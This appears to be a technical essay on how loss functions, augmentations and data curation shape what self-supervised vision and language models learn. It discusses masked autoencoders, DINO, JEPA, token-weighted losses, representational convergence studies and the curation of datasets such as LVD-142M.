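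The result does not hold for every kind of image. Balestriero and LeCun also derived a measure of how well the best representation for reconstruction serves a given classification task. On images without backgrounds, reconstruction and classification were closely aligned even when the representation had only a fifth as many numbers as the image. Backgrounds, higher resolution and finer categories all reduced this alignment.

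**The order of learning** adds to the problem, because the model learns high-variance directions first. In the simplest case, where a single linear layer learns to copy its input, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error in a direction by 1 − 2*ηλ*, where *λ* is that direction's variance and *η* the step size. With *η* = 0.01, the factor is 0.82 for brightness and 0.98 for ear shape. After ten steps, about 14% of the brightness error remains, compared with 82% of the ear-shape error. Balestriero and LeCun found that deep autoencoders also learned the high-variance directions first, and learned the ones most useful for recognition last. They argue that this is why the accuracy of masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, keeps rising even after 1,600 passes through the data.

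**Networks with the same reconstruction loss can also differ in how useful their representations are for classification.** Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs from ten categories. In each pair, one network was trained only to reconstruct the images, and the other had an additional loss for classifying them. Networks with the same reconstruction error, on both training and test images, ranged from 50% to almost 90% in classification accuracy. The reconstruction loss did not favor the better representation, and the classification loss that produced it relied on human labels.

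**Masking and noise** are two ways to make reconstruction harder without labels. A denoising autoencoder is trained to restore an original image from a damaged copy. The damage can be Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to every pixel. Balestriero and LeCun proved that, for linear networks, Gaussian noise of any strength does not change how useful the representation is for any later classification task. This is because the noise adds the same variance to every direction, so the ranking of directions by variance stays the same.

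Masking changes the order because the network has to infer hidden pixels from others, which makes patterns that link different parts of the image more useful. Balestriero and LeCun solved the linear case exactly and calculated that masking aligns reconstruction more closely with classification on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. On images of Arabic digits, where the two goals were already aligned, masking hurt unless it hid single pixels. The best patch size varied between datasets. Their mathematics can identify a type of noise that will never make a difference, but predicting whether any other type will help or hurt requires knowing the task.

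"Perception" in these experiments means sorting pictures into categories that people defined. For a different task, such as estimating a room's brightness, the top directions could well be the useful ones.

### Pixio's case for pixels

*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defends pixel prediction with a masked autoencoder called Pixio. The original masked autoencoder divides an image into patches, hides 75% of them and passes only the visible ones to the encoder. A smaller network, the decoder, then predicts the hidden pixels. After training, researchers discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

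Pixio mainly changes two parts of this design. The original hides individual patches, so the network can often fill a gap by copying from neighboring patches. Pixio hides blocks of 4×4 patches, which makes copying less useful. The original decoder has 8 layers, and Yang and colleagues suspect that this is too few and forces the encoder's last layers to store fine detail for the decoder. In one large version of the original network, the best features for several tasks came from around the 20th of the encoder's 32 layers. With Pixio's 32-layer decoder, the encoder's final layers were nearly as good as its best ones.

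Pixio was trained on 2 billion web images, sampled by how hard they were to reconstruct, and then tested on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes with measured distances. With its encoder frozen and a new network trained on top to estimate depth, the typical error was 0.268 metres, compared with 0.465 for the original masked autoencoder and 0.320 for DINOv3, a leading network that learns by matching representations instead of pixels.

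This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because Pixio and DINOv3 also differ in architecture and training images. Each encoder was trained to imitate a larger network, which has 5.4 billion weights in Pixio's case. Still, the comparison shows that pixel prediction can produce an excellent representation for at least one demanding task.

It also does not contradict Balestriero and LeCun. Depth depends on edges, shading and texture, details that an object classifier can often ignore. On ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, a linear probe on Pixio did worse than one on DINOv3, although DINOv3's training data included ImageNet pictures and Pixio's did not deliberately include any. Yang and colleagues also found that plain reconstruction was not enough. When they scored the network on visible patches as well as hidden ones, results on later tasks became substantially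 worse.

Yang and colleagues claim that pixels introduce less human bias than other targets, since people decide only which pictures to take, not which features to emphasise. That claim can be tested with their trials below, which all used the same training images and squared-error loss and hid 75% of each image. Segmentation means assigning every pixel to a category such as "wall" or "chair".

| Decoder layers | Block hidden at once | ImageNet accuracy (%) | NYUv2 depth error | Segmentation score |
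|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 patch | 35.3 | 0.431 | 35.8 |
| 8 | 2×2 patches | 54.3 | 0.362 | 41.8 |
| 8 | 4×4 patches | 43.3 | 0.373 | 42.7 |
| 32 | 1 patch | 55.8 | 0.410 | 40.4 |
| 32 | 2×2 patches | 63.3 | 0.358 | 44.5 |
| 32 | 4×4 patches | 63.5 | 0.387 | 43.5 |

With the 8-layer decoder, hiding 2×2 blocks of patches instead of single patches raised ImageNet accuracy by 19 points. Increasing the blocks to 4×4 lowered accuracy by 11 points and made depth estimates slightly worse, but improved segmentation. The best block size for depth also changed with the share of the image hidden. When the same network hid 62.5% of the image instead of 75%, 4×4 blocks gave a lower depth error than 2×2 (0.356 against 0.378). A bigger decoder did not always help. In a wider version, going from 16 to 48 decoder layers cut ImageNet accuracy from 58.3% to 32.0%.

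The pixels do not determine which of these settings is right. Yang and colleagues, like the designers of CARMEN, judged them by scores on tasks that people had chosen. Their claim of less bias is reasonable when the method is compared with category labels, or with a rule that changes of colour should not matter. But a person still has to choose the mask and the decoder, which strongly affect which information the encoder makes accessible. Yang and colleagues call random masking an artificial distortion that introduces undesirable biases. They hope to replace it by predicting future video frames, which would supply a target without hiding anything.

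### Changing the weights in the loss

Designers can also give some pixels or tokens more weight than others. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) gives more weight to the pixels that affect a particular controller. A second term in its loss penalises any reconstruction that would lead the controller to act differently than it would on the original image. Relevance therefore depends on a controller that the designers supply.

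*StarWM* (2026) learns which regions to reconstruct without using a task reward. One signal comes from inferring an agent's action from what changed on the screen, which picks out things the agent can control. This works less well for objects that move passively, such as the ball in a ball-and-cup game. Another signal favours predictable objects and can wrongly mark a moving background as relevant. The method avoids reconstructing much irrelevant detail, but it replaces the assumption that all pixels matter equally with one that controllable and predictable things matter more.

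For text, the best-known method is the one that Lin and colleagues introduced in *Rho-1*. They first train a reference model on a small, carefully chosen dataset. For each token *x*ᵢ in a much larger collection, they then compute the excess loss

*L*_Δ(*x*ᵢ) = *L*_θ(*x*ᵢ) − *L*_RM(*x*ᵢ)

where *L*_θ is the loss of the model in training and *L*_RM that of the reference model. Only the tokens with the highest excess loss count towards training, 60% of them for the smaller model and 70% for the larger. The others remain in the text as context.

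Suppose the model in training has a loss of 4 nats on a token in a proof and the reference model has a loss of 1. The excess loss is 3, so the token is likely to be selected. On a token in a random serial number, the losses might be 9 and 8.8, an excess of only 0.2. A common word that both models predict easily also has an excess near zero. The method selects tokens that the model in training has not learned but that the reference model, which was trained on the chosen data, can predict.

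The chosen data for mathematics came to 0.5 billion tokens, partly written by GPT models and partly selected by people. A general set contained 1.9 billion tokens from open datasets. When Lin and colleagues continued training TinyLlama on mathematical web pages, its average accuracy on nine tests was 21.6% with the ordinary loss and 38.1% with the selective loss. Selective training computed the loss on 9 billion tokens instead of 15 billion.

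In a further experiment, the reference model learned from the same web pages as the main model, and the score combined the reference model's loss with its uncertainty about the next token. On the six tests that appear in both experiments, the ordinary model averaged 21.5%, the model whose reference model learned from those web pages averaged 24.8%, and the one whose reference model learned from specially chosen data averaged 44.1%. The scoring rule also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, but most of the improvement seems to have come from the examples that people had picked for the reference model. Even the web pages came from a collection that someone had assembled to cover mathematics.

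Some later methods keep the reference model, some replace it, and others use the model being trained to score its own tokens. *MuCPT* (2025) trains a reference model on a selected set of texts about music. It then gives less weight to tokens that the reference model predicts poorly, rather than dropping them, so unusual passages count less if they do not resemble the selected texts.

Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, use word counts instead of a reference model. A token's weight before rescaling is

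*w* = *tf* × [ln((1 + *N*)/(1 + *df*)) + 1]

where *tf* is how often the token occurs in its own passage, *N* is the number of recent passages and *df* is how many of them contain it. With *N* = 128, a drug name that occurs once, in one passage only, gets a weight of about 5.2. The word "the" occurs in every passage, so its bracket equals 1, but if it appears 12 times in the same passage as the drug, each occurrence gets a weight of 12. The formula is meant to favour informative words, yet here it ranks "the" above the drug.

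Li and colleagues tested the method mainly as a way to reduce verbatim copying of training text. Across five models, it shortened the longest copied string by 14% on average, with little change in general performance. These experiments did not test whether the weights correspond to what matters in a text.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) weights each token by how confident the model being trained is in it, which raised average accuracy from 15.92% to 31.58% in its experiments. *PriFT* (2026) finds that such weights shift as the model changes and can reinforce its existing tendencies. Taking the weights from a frozen copy of the original model worked better. Freezing alone did not explain the benefit, because training the copy on as few as 2,000 of the new examples before freezing it made the results substantially worse. With more such training, the results were worse than those from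 using the weights of the model being trained.

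## How training on paired views decides which differences to ignore

A reconstruction loss penalises a network for every pixel it gets wrong. Joint-embedding training instead teaches an encoder to give nearby representations to two views of one example, such as two altered copies of a photograph. Anything that differs between the views makes this harder, so the encoder learns to leave it out. Designers usually produce the views by augmentation, such as cropping the photograph or shifting its colours, and their choice of changes largely determines what the encoder ignores.

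### Matching two views

Suppose photographs vary in only two independent ways, shape *s* and colour *c*, and the encoder outputs a single number, *z* = *as* + *bc*. Both views of a photograph have the same shape, but the designers have shifted the colour of each by an independent random amount, *δ*₁ and *δ*₂, with a variance of 0.5. The average squared difference between the two outputs is

E[(*z*₁ − *z*₂)²] = *b*² E[(*δ*₁ − *δ*₂)²] = *b*²

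The encoder can reduce this to zero by setting both *a* and *b* to zero, but every photograph then gets the same output, a failure known as collapse. If the designers rule out collapse by requiring *a*² + *b*² = 1, the best solution is *b* = 0, and the output depends only on shape. If the designers had distorted the shapes instead and left the colours unchanged, the same calculation would give *a* = 0.

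Ignoring colour helps with recognising cars, because a red car and a blue car of the same model get the same output, *z*. But a ripe tomato and an unripe one of the same shape also get the same *z*, so no classifier that uses only *z* can tell them apart. The loss is equally low whether or not the task needs colour.

Real networks need other protection against collapse. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, divide the methods into two families. Contrastive learning pulls the views of one photograph together and pushes those of different photographs apart. Its most common loss is

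*L* = −ln [e^(sim(*z*, *z*⁺)/*τ*) / Σⱼ e^(sim(*z*, *z*ⱼ)/*τ*)]

where sim measures the similarity of two representations, *z*⁺ is the other view of the same photograph, the sum runs over *z*⁺ and views of other photographs, and *τ* is a constant that designers choose. Take *τ* = 0.5 and three other photographs. If the matching view has a similarity of 0.9 and the others 0.1, the loss is about 0.47. If all the outputs are equal, it is ln 4, or about 1.39, so collapse no longer pays.

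The second family does not compare a photograph with other photographs. Barlow Twins, for example, penalizes duplication among the numbers in a representation. BYOL trains the encoder to match the output of a second network, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the encoder's own.

### Content and style

Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved what this kind of training recovers under ideal conditions. They treat an image as the product of hidden factors, which they divide into content and style. Content is whatever stays the same in both views, and style is whatever may change. Their main theorem concerns an encoder *g* that minimises

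E‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x̃*)‖² − *H*(*g*(*x*))

where *x* and *x̃* are the two views and *H* is the entropy, a measure of how widely the outputs spread. The theorem says that the output of such an encoder contains all the information about content and depends on nothing else.

The proof assumes that the factors are continuous, that a smooth, reversible process turns them into images, and that almost every combination of factors can occur. It also assumes that augmentation never alters content, but that every style factor has some chance of changing and, when it does, can take any value in some range around the original. The encoder must have exactly as many outputs as there are content factors, and training must reach the lowest possible loss with unlimited data.

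An encoder that uses only content gives both views the same output, so the first term of the loss is zero, and it can still spread its outputs evenly. If the output also depended on a style factor, it would sometimes differ between the views, which would raise the loss. If the encoder discarded part of the content, it would have less information with which to spread its outputs.

"Content" in this theorem is a technical term for whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, and everything else is style. A tomato's ripeness, for example, is content unless designers shift the colours, which makes it style. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that the choice of augmentation implicitly defines this division, and they advise particular care in medical imaging.

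They first tested the theorem on artificial data. They tried to predict each factor from the representation and reported *R*², the share of the factor's variation that the predictor explained. With independent factors, *R*² was 1.00 for content and 0.07 for style. When style partly depended on content, *R*² for style rose to 0.80, because the predictor could infer much of the style from the content. An encoder trained to ignore colour may therefore still allow good guesses about colour if shape and colour are correlated in the data.

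The second test used Causal3DIdent, a set of computer-generated pictures that the team made for it. Each picture shows one of seven objects, such as a teapot, a hare or a cow, under a coloured spotlight. Because the team set every factor in the scene, they could check which ones the representation kept. The scores for object class below are accuracies, for which guessing gives 0.14, and the other scores are *R*².

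| How the views differ | Object class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Scene rendered again with new hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

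Training with colour distortion made the encoder ignore hue, and crops made it ignore position. With small crops alone, the encoder kept the background colour and none of the other factors the team measured. Two small crops of an image nearly always share a background, so matching its colour was enough to keep the loss low.

The results also depart from the theorem. Neither cropping nor colour distortion changes an object's class, so class should count as content throughout, yet the encoder recovered it reliably only when the team combined the two augmentations or changed the scene itself. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that distorting an image adds variation absent from the original scenes, which the encoder can use as a shortcut. They also describe class as the only content left when crops and colour distortion are combined, but their table shows that position was still partly recoverable.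 The encoder had eight outputs in every test, and they found elsewhere that spare outputs tend to encode style.

### Training with fewer augmentations

If the encoder learns what to ignore from augmentations, it should perform much worse without them. Two early methods, SimCLR and BYOL, did. When they were trained on ImageNet-1k, a standard set of about a million photographs, with crops as the only augmentation, SimCLR's accuracy fell by 27.6 points and BYOL's by 13.1.

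Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, pointed out that augmentations do two things at once. They teach the encoder to ignore certain changes, and they also give it more varied pictures to learn from. The team separated these effects by training DINOv2, a joint-embedding method from Meta, in four settings:

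- **Original** crops each view differently and gives each its own random colour changes, blur and flips.
- **Shared** crops each view differently but applies the same colour changes, blur and flips to all views of a photograph.
- **Crop + Resize** uses only crops of random size, enlarged or shrunk to a standard size.
- **Crop** uses only crops at a fixed zoom.

The Shared control separates the two effects. The encoder still sees photographs in many colours, but the views it must match have the same colour shift, so the loss does not reward it for ignoring colour. Compared with Original, Shared scored 1.3 points lower on ImageNet when trained on ImageNet-1k, 1.0 lower when trained on the larger ImageNet-22k, and 0.4 lower when trained on LVD-142M, a collection of 142 million images. Removing the extra variety as well, as Crop + Resize does, lowered accuracy much more on the small dataset but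 only a little on the large ones. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentations help mainly by adding variety.

Their measurements suggest that Shared removed only part of the invariance. The average similarity between the representations of 16 augmented copies of the same image was 0.69 for Original, 0.64 for Shared and 0.56 for Crop. An encoder can apparently become fairly insensitive to colour without being explicitly rewarded for it.

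With the Crop setting and ImageNet-22k, a linear probe reached 84.0% accuracy on ImageNet. Part of this model's training also hid patches of the image. Removing the hidden patches and their loss from training on LVD-142M lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 82.1% with Crop, and from 84.4% to 84.0% with Original. So the encoder did not need colour distortion to learn to recognise objects, even though the objects in Causal3DIdent were almost impossible to recognise after training with crops alone. The two studies used very different networks and amounts of data, and real photographs contain many more clues to an object than its background colour.

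The data still reflected people's choices. ImageNet-22k has about 14 million images under roughly 22,000 headings. Its builders took the headings from a dictionary-like database, searched the web for matching pictures and paid people to check them. DINOv2 was trained without the headings, but they determined which pictures were in its training data. The test, ImageNet classification, uses a smaller set of the same kind of headings.

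The training settings mattered too. Training with Crop + Resize on ImageNet-1k gave 49.6% accuracy with settings tuned for long training on large datasets, and 78.7% with settings tuned for the small dataset. Changing the learning rate alone accounted for most of the difference. Scale also doesn't remove every advantage of augmentation. The gap between Original and the better of the two crop-only settings grew from 0.6 points in the smaller networks to 1.5 in the largest.

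Moutakanni and colleagues also took encoders trained on ImageNet-22k and tested them on satellite images and chest X-rays, which were not used in the training. Crop beat Original in five of six tests. Crop scored 82.5 and Original 80.0 on VinDr, an X-ray dataset, and 60.9 and 59.0 on FireRisk, which grades wildfire danger from aerial images. On CheXpert, another X-ray dataset, Crop was behind, at 83.0 to 83.3. These differences are small, but they fit the tomato example, since a rule that suits photographs of objects may discard something that matters in an X-ray.

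It is hard to predict which rule will suit a task. On traffic signs, Crop scored 85.1, Original 80.3 and Crop + Resize 76.3. Flips, which make a left-turn sign match a right-turn sign, don't fully explain this order, because only Original uses them and it came second. On company logos the order was reversed, with Crop + Resize at 80.8, Original at 80.1 and Crop at 76.9.

### Where DINO's attention goes

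DINOv2 builds on DINO, a 2021 method that trains two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. The student learns to produce the same output for one crop of a picture as the teacher does for another crop of the same picture, and the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. In DINOv2's standard setup, large crops cover 32% to 100% of the picture and small crops cover 5% to 32%. The student therefore learns to produce nearly the same output for a small crop of a dog's ear as the teacher does for a view of most of the dog.

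DINO became known for attention weights that, when mapped, roughly trace the outline of the main object in a picture, although nobody supplied outlines or category names during training. Its transformer has one extra token that collects information about the whole picture. In the last layer, several heads give most of this token's attention to the patches that show the main object.

A plausible explanation is that the main object is what the crops most often share. This depends on the photographs as well as the loss. People tend to center one prominent thing in a picture, and ImageNet's builders looked for pictures of named things. In a crowded street scene, one crop may show a bus and another a shop window, and matching them would teach the encoder less about either. An encoder that picks out the subject of a photograph may therefore be recovering the photographer's choice of subject.

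Attention weights alone don't show what a network relies on. An object-shaped attention map is therefore only a reason to test whether the network relies on the object, for instance by covering the object up.

### Predicting representations

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) both match representations and hide patches. In I-JEPA, the version for still images, an encoder processes a visible part of the picture. A second network, the predictor, takes the encoder's output and the positions of several hidden blocks, and predicts the representations that a teacher network produces for those blocks. As in DINO, the teacher's weights are a moving average of the encoder's.

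This changes which errors training penalizes. A network that reconstructs a lawn in pixels is penalized for every misplaced blade of grass, while a JEPA is penalized only for errors in predicting what the teacher's representation includes. If that representation records only "grass", the individual blades don't add to the training error. The network thus partly determines its own targets. Designers still choose the size and position of the hidden blocks, a choice that made a large difference for Pixio and V-JEPA 2.

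Moutakanni and colleagues' comparison includes I-JEPA, which predicts representations, and a masked autoencoder, which predicts pixels. Both used networks of the same size trained on ImageNet-1k. I-JEPA was better at recognising objects (79.3% against 78.0%) and plant and animal species (47.6% against 42.2%). The masked autoencoder was better at segmentation (33.3 against 31.1) and at estimating depth (an error of 0.482 against 0.537). Predicting representations therefore seems to favour the identity of things over their exact layout, although the two methods differ in more than what they predict.

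DINOv2 provides a cleaner comparison. It adds a similar loss for predicting the representations of hidden patches, and it trains the Original setting on LVD-142M with and without this loss. Adding the loss, which applies patch by patch, made local information more accessible and raised the segmentation score from 41.4 to 45.6. Species recognition fell slightly, from 74.7% to 73.6%.

LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun proposed in 2025, simplifies the protection against collapse. It replaces the teacher network with a penalty that pushes the representations towards a Gaussian cloud with equal spread in every direction. The argument for this shape is that no direction should have an advantage when the later task is unknown. But equal spread doesn't determine what information the representations contain, which still depends on which views the designers train the network to match. In the toy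 example, representations of shape could have the same spread as representations of colour.

### Whether the objective washes out with scale

The gaps between Moutakanni and colleagues' four settings shrank as the data grew. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the much broader claim that networks with different objectives, trained on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If they are right, a designer's choice of loss affects how quickly a network learns a representation but has less and less effect on which representation it learns.

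To compare networks whose representations have different lengths and formats, Huh and colleagues look at neighbours. They take *n* examples and find the *k* nearest neighbours of each in network A's representations, *N*ᴬ(*i*), and in network B's, *N*ᴮ(*i*). The alignment score is the average share that the two have in common:

score = (1/*nk*) Σᵢ |*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)|

For a vision model and a language model, the examples are Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The score goes up when the pictures that the vision model places near a picture of a heron have captions that the language model places near the heron's caption.

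Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Better language models also aligned more closely with vision models, although the alignment score reached only 0.16. On average, 1.6 out of ten neighbours matched, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance in a set of 1,024 pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the alignment is weak or is strong but obscured by noise.

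They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove a result for certain contrastive learners that treat observations close together in time as matching pairs. The similarity that such a learner assigns to observations *a* and *b* approaches, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information,

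PMI(*a*, *b*) = ln [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))]

which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If each occurs 1% of the time and they occur together 0.5% of the time, the PMI is ln 50, or about 3.9. If pictures and words each recorded every event completely, they would have the same co-occurrences, and learners trained on either would arrive at the same similarities.

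Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and captions each leave things out. The proof also assumes that the pairs of observations are already given. If a designer pairs a photograph of a red tomato with a green-tinted copy, that pairing does not occur naturally, and a learner trained on such pairs will converge on different similarities than one trained on naturally occurring pairs.

Four studies from 2026 disagree about how much convergence there is. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures of convergence rise with network size even when there is no relationship. Longer representations look more alike by chance, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times, set a threshold that only 5% of the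 shuffled scores would normally exceed, and rescaled the real score so that the threshold became zero. For example, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.125.

One of the affected measures is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of examples at once. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which examples they place close together, but not in the distances between them.

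In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) examined how finely vision and language models agree about which items are neighbours. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When they increased the collection to 15 million and still compared ten neighbours, the agreement score for DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection, the score was stable. The models agreed about broad categories but arranged the members of each category differently.

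Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data scored much higher on the same test, between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. These pairs included DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to captions, so models with quite different objectives still shared a good deal of fine structure. This suggests that switching from pictures to words changes that structure more than switching objectives does.

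Richer descriptions closed only part of the gap between pictures and words. Koepke and colleagues gave the language models captions of up to 500 words, but agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. They also checked whether newer language models followed the trend Huh and colleagues had found. When they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted the newer models' alignment worse than a flat average would have. The trend partly held when they measured ability by two tests closer to ordinary text prediction.

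A third study, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), distinguishes relations between examples from exact distances and argues that the relations converge across the whole collection as well as locally. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the examples. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that about 88% of the links that picture and language models share connect nearest neighbours, so the measure mostly repeats the local result. They also dispute the correction by Gröger and colleagues. In one family of language models, correcting the best match over all layers turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the correction did not reverse the trend. They regard convergence of the overall structure as an open question.

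Similarity between networks need not come from learning either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured a similarity (CKA) of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between the same models after training, so training made them less alike. Part of the similarity must therefore come from the architecture and from the texts used in the comparison, since even a random network tends to represent two nearly identical sentences similarly. This result is in tension with *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), which calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but also reports no consensus on what networks converge to.

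Researchers do find differences between objectives when they look within one kind of data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of images. It tested whether two models that are relatively alike on one set, such as photographs of animals, are also relatively alike on another, such as satellite images. This depended strongly on the training objective, while architecture and size seemed to matter little. Self-supervised models had more consistent similarities than models trained on category labels or captions.

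Shi and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why changing the training objective could affect some parts of what a model learns but not others. In a simplified model of contrastive learning, two learners trained with different losses rank pairs of examples by closeness in the same order, but differ in how much closer some pairs are than others. Tests on that model confirmed the main predictions, but several predictions failed on ordinary trained networks.

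Even complete convergence would not show why the networks agree. People took the photographs and wrote the text, so a shared ranking could reflect the world, human interests or both. Huh and colleagues also note that developers often try to build systems that perform as people do, which could push networks towards human-like representations even if other kinds would work as well.

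## Who chooses the training data

Researchers usually call a dataset "uncurated" if nobody has picked or weighted its examples for training. Such a dataset still reflects many human choices, because people decided which photographs to take, which pages to write, and what to post or link to.

YFCC100M holds about 100 million images that Flickr users released between 2007 and 2012. *e-means* (2026) describes them as mostly amateur photographs, with some CCTV frames, screenshots and, because of technical glitches, pictures of a single colour. Product photographs and text-heavy images such as documents dominated the two billion images that Yang and colleagues collected from the wider web to train Pixio. The choice of collection therefore affects whether a network trains mainly on personal scenes, such as holidays and birthdays, or on product photographs and documents.

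Raw collections have usually also been through some filtering. *DINOv2* (2023) describes its pool of 1.2 billion web images as uncurated, but unsafe links, sexual content and duplicates had already been removed and faces blurred. The pool for *DINOv3* (2025) came from public Instagram posts that the platform had already moderated.

Researchers disagree about which datasets are curated. *DINOv3* cites *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) as an example of training without curation, but that paper describes its own "data curation approach". Asking who selected which data, and by what rule, is therefore more informative than asking whether a dataset is curated.

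### Video from a child's head camera

SAYCam is a much less selected source. It contains video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads for about two hours a week, from age 6 months to about 32 months. According to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025), the families were strongly encouraged to record one of the two hours at a fixed time and the other at a random time, which limited parents' ability to pick interesting moments. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reports a total of 472 hours, including 194 from a child known as S. Nobody framed the video for a viewer, although adults chose the child's surroundings and the child chose where to turn.

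In 2020, Orhan, Gupta and Lake trained networks on this video without labels. They cut the video into segments and trained a network to identify which segment a frame came from. Frames from one segment tend to show the same things from changing angles, so recognising those things across angles helps the network succeed. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports that representations of high-level visual categories emerged. Researchers test for these representations using 58,000 frames labelled with 26 classes. The labels come mainly from transcribers' notes on the object the child was looking at.

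Vong and colleagues (2024) added language by training a contrastive network to match frames from child S's video with the words people were saying at the time. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to extend this work to all three children and seven times as much data. Caregivers often name what a child is looking at, so the speech reflects an adult's judgment of what matters in the scene, even though nobody meant it as a label.

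Other work has found that the order of an infant's experience helps a network learn, and that a network can learn from the video in a single pass with a small memory. However, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* tests whether networks find physically impossible events more surprising than possible ones, and argues that even video from a child's point of view may not be enough to learn intuitive physics.

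Filtering with a trained model can also reintroduce curation. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) trains on clips that contain speech, and keeps a clip only if X-CLIP, a network already trained to match video with text, scores the similarity between the video and the transcribed speech above 0.1. This leaves 138 of 478 hours. For much of a child's day, nobody describes what is happening, and the filter removes most of that footage.

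### Retrieval from seed datasets

Most large vision models are trained on web images selected for their resemblance to datasets people have already built. DINOv2's designers first chose a set of these datasets to cover a range of later tasks. The set included ImageNet-22k, Google Landmarks and smaller collections of flowers, aircraft, pets and street scenes.

An encoder then computed a representation, or embedding, of every seed image and web image. The similarity of two images *s* and *r* is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings,

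*m*(*s*, *r*) = *f*(*s*)·*f*(*r*) / (‖*f*(*s*)‖ ‖*f*(*r*)‖)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The encoder had learned without labels, but from the pictures in ImageNet-22k. *DINOv2* says that its filtering uses no pretrained encoder, which is hard to reconcile with this step.

The team removed near-duplicates and images too similar to those in their tests, which left 744 million web images to search. For each picture in a large seed dataset, they took the four most similar web images, or 32 for ImageNet-1k. For small seed datasets, they divided the pool into 100,000 clusters of similar images and took 10,000 images from every cluster that matched more than three seed pictures, up to a million per dataset. They thus selected a million web images using the 1,020 training photographs in a collection of flowers.

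The final corpus, LVD-142M, has 142 million images. Of these, 112 million (79%) either come from ImageNet-22k or were retrieved because they resemble images in one of the two ImageNet datasets.

To measure the effect of selection, the team trained the same network for the same number of steps on LVD-142M and on 142 million random images from the web source. Selection raised accuracy from 83.3% to 85.8% on ImageNet, and from 68.0% to 82.3% on a 2018 test of plant and animal species. The team cites the species result as evidence that curation helps in new domains, because that test was not a seed. But training on ImageNet-22k alone gave 81.1% on the same test, so the gain may come largely from the many living things in ImageNet. On Places205, a scene-recognition test that was also not a seed, selection raised accuracy by only 0.4 points.

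On ADE20K, a segmentation test, training on the random images gave a higher score than training on the selected ones (48.5 to 47.7), even though a million of the selected images had been retrieved because they resembled ADE20K's training pictures. Such retrieval evidently does not guarantee better results on the task.

DINOv3's designers combined three sets of images, each chosen differently. They selected the first, 1,689 million images, from a pool of about 17 billion Instagram images by balancing clusters, a method that needs no seeds. They selected the second by seed retrieval, and the third consisted of existing public datasets. One training batch in ten contained only images from ImageNet-1k. That dataset has 1.3 million images, less than 0.1% of the number in the clustered set, so training used its images over a hundred times more often than equal sampling would have.

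The designers compared the ingredients in shorter training runs. In the table, ObjectNet contains pictures of everyday objects in unusual positions, and the Paris test measures whether a model can find other pictures of the same landmark.

| Training data | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Species (2021) | Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Clustering | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
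| Retrieval | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Designers' mixture | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Retrieval did better than clustering on the ImageNet and species tests but worse on the ObjectNet and landmark tests. Anyone choosing between the two methods would need to know which tests matter more.

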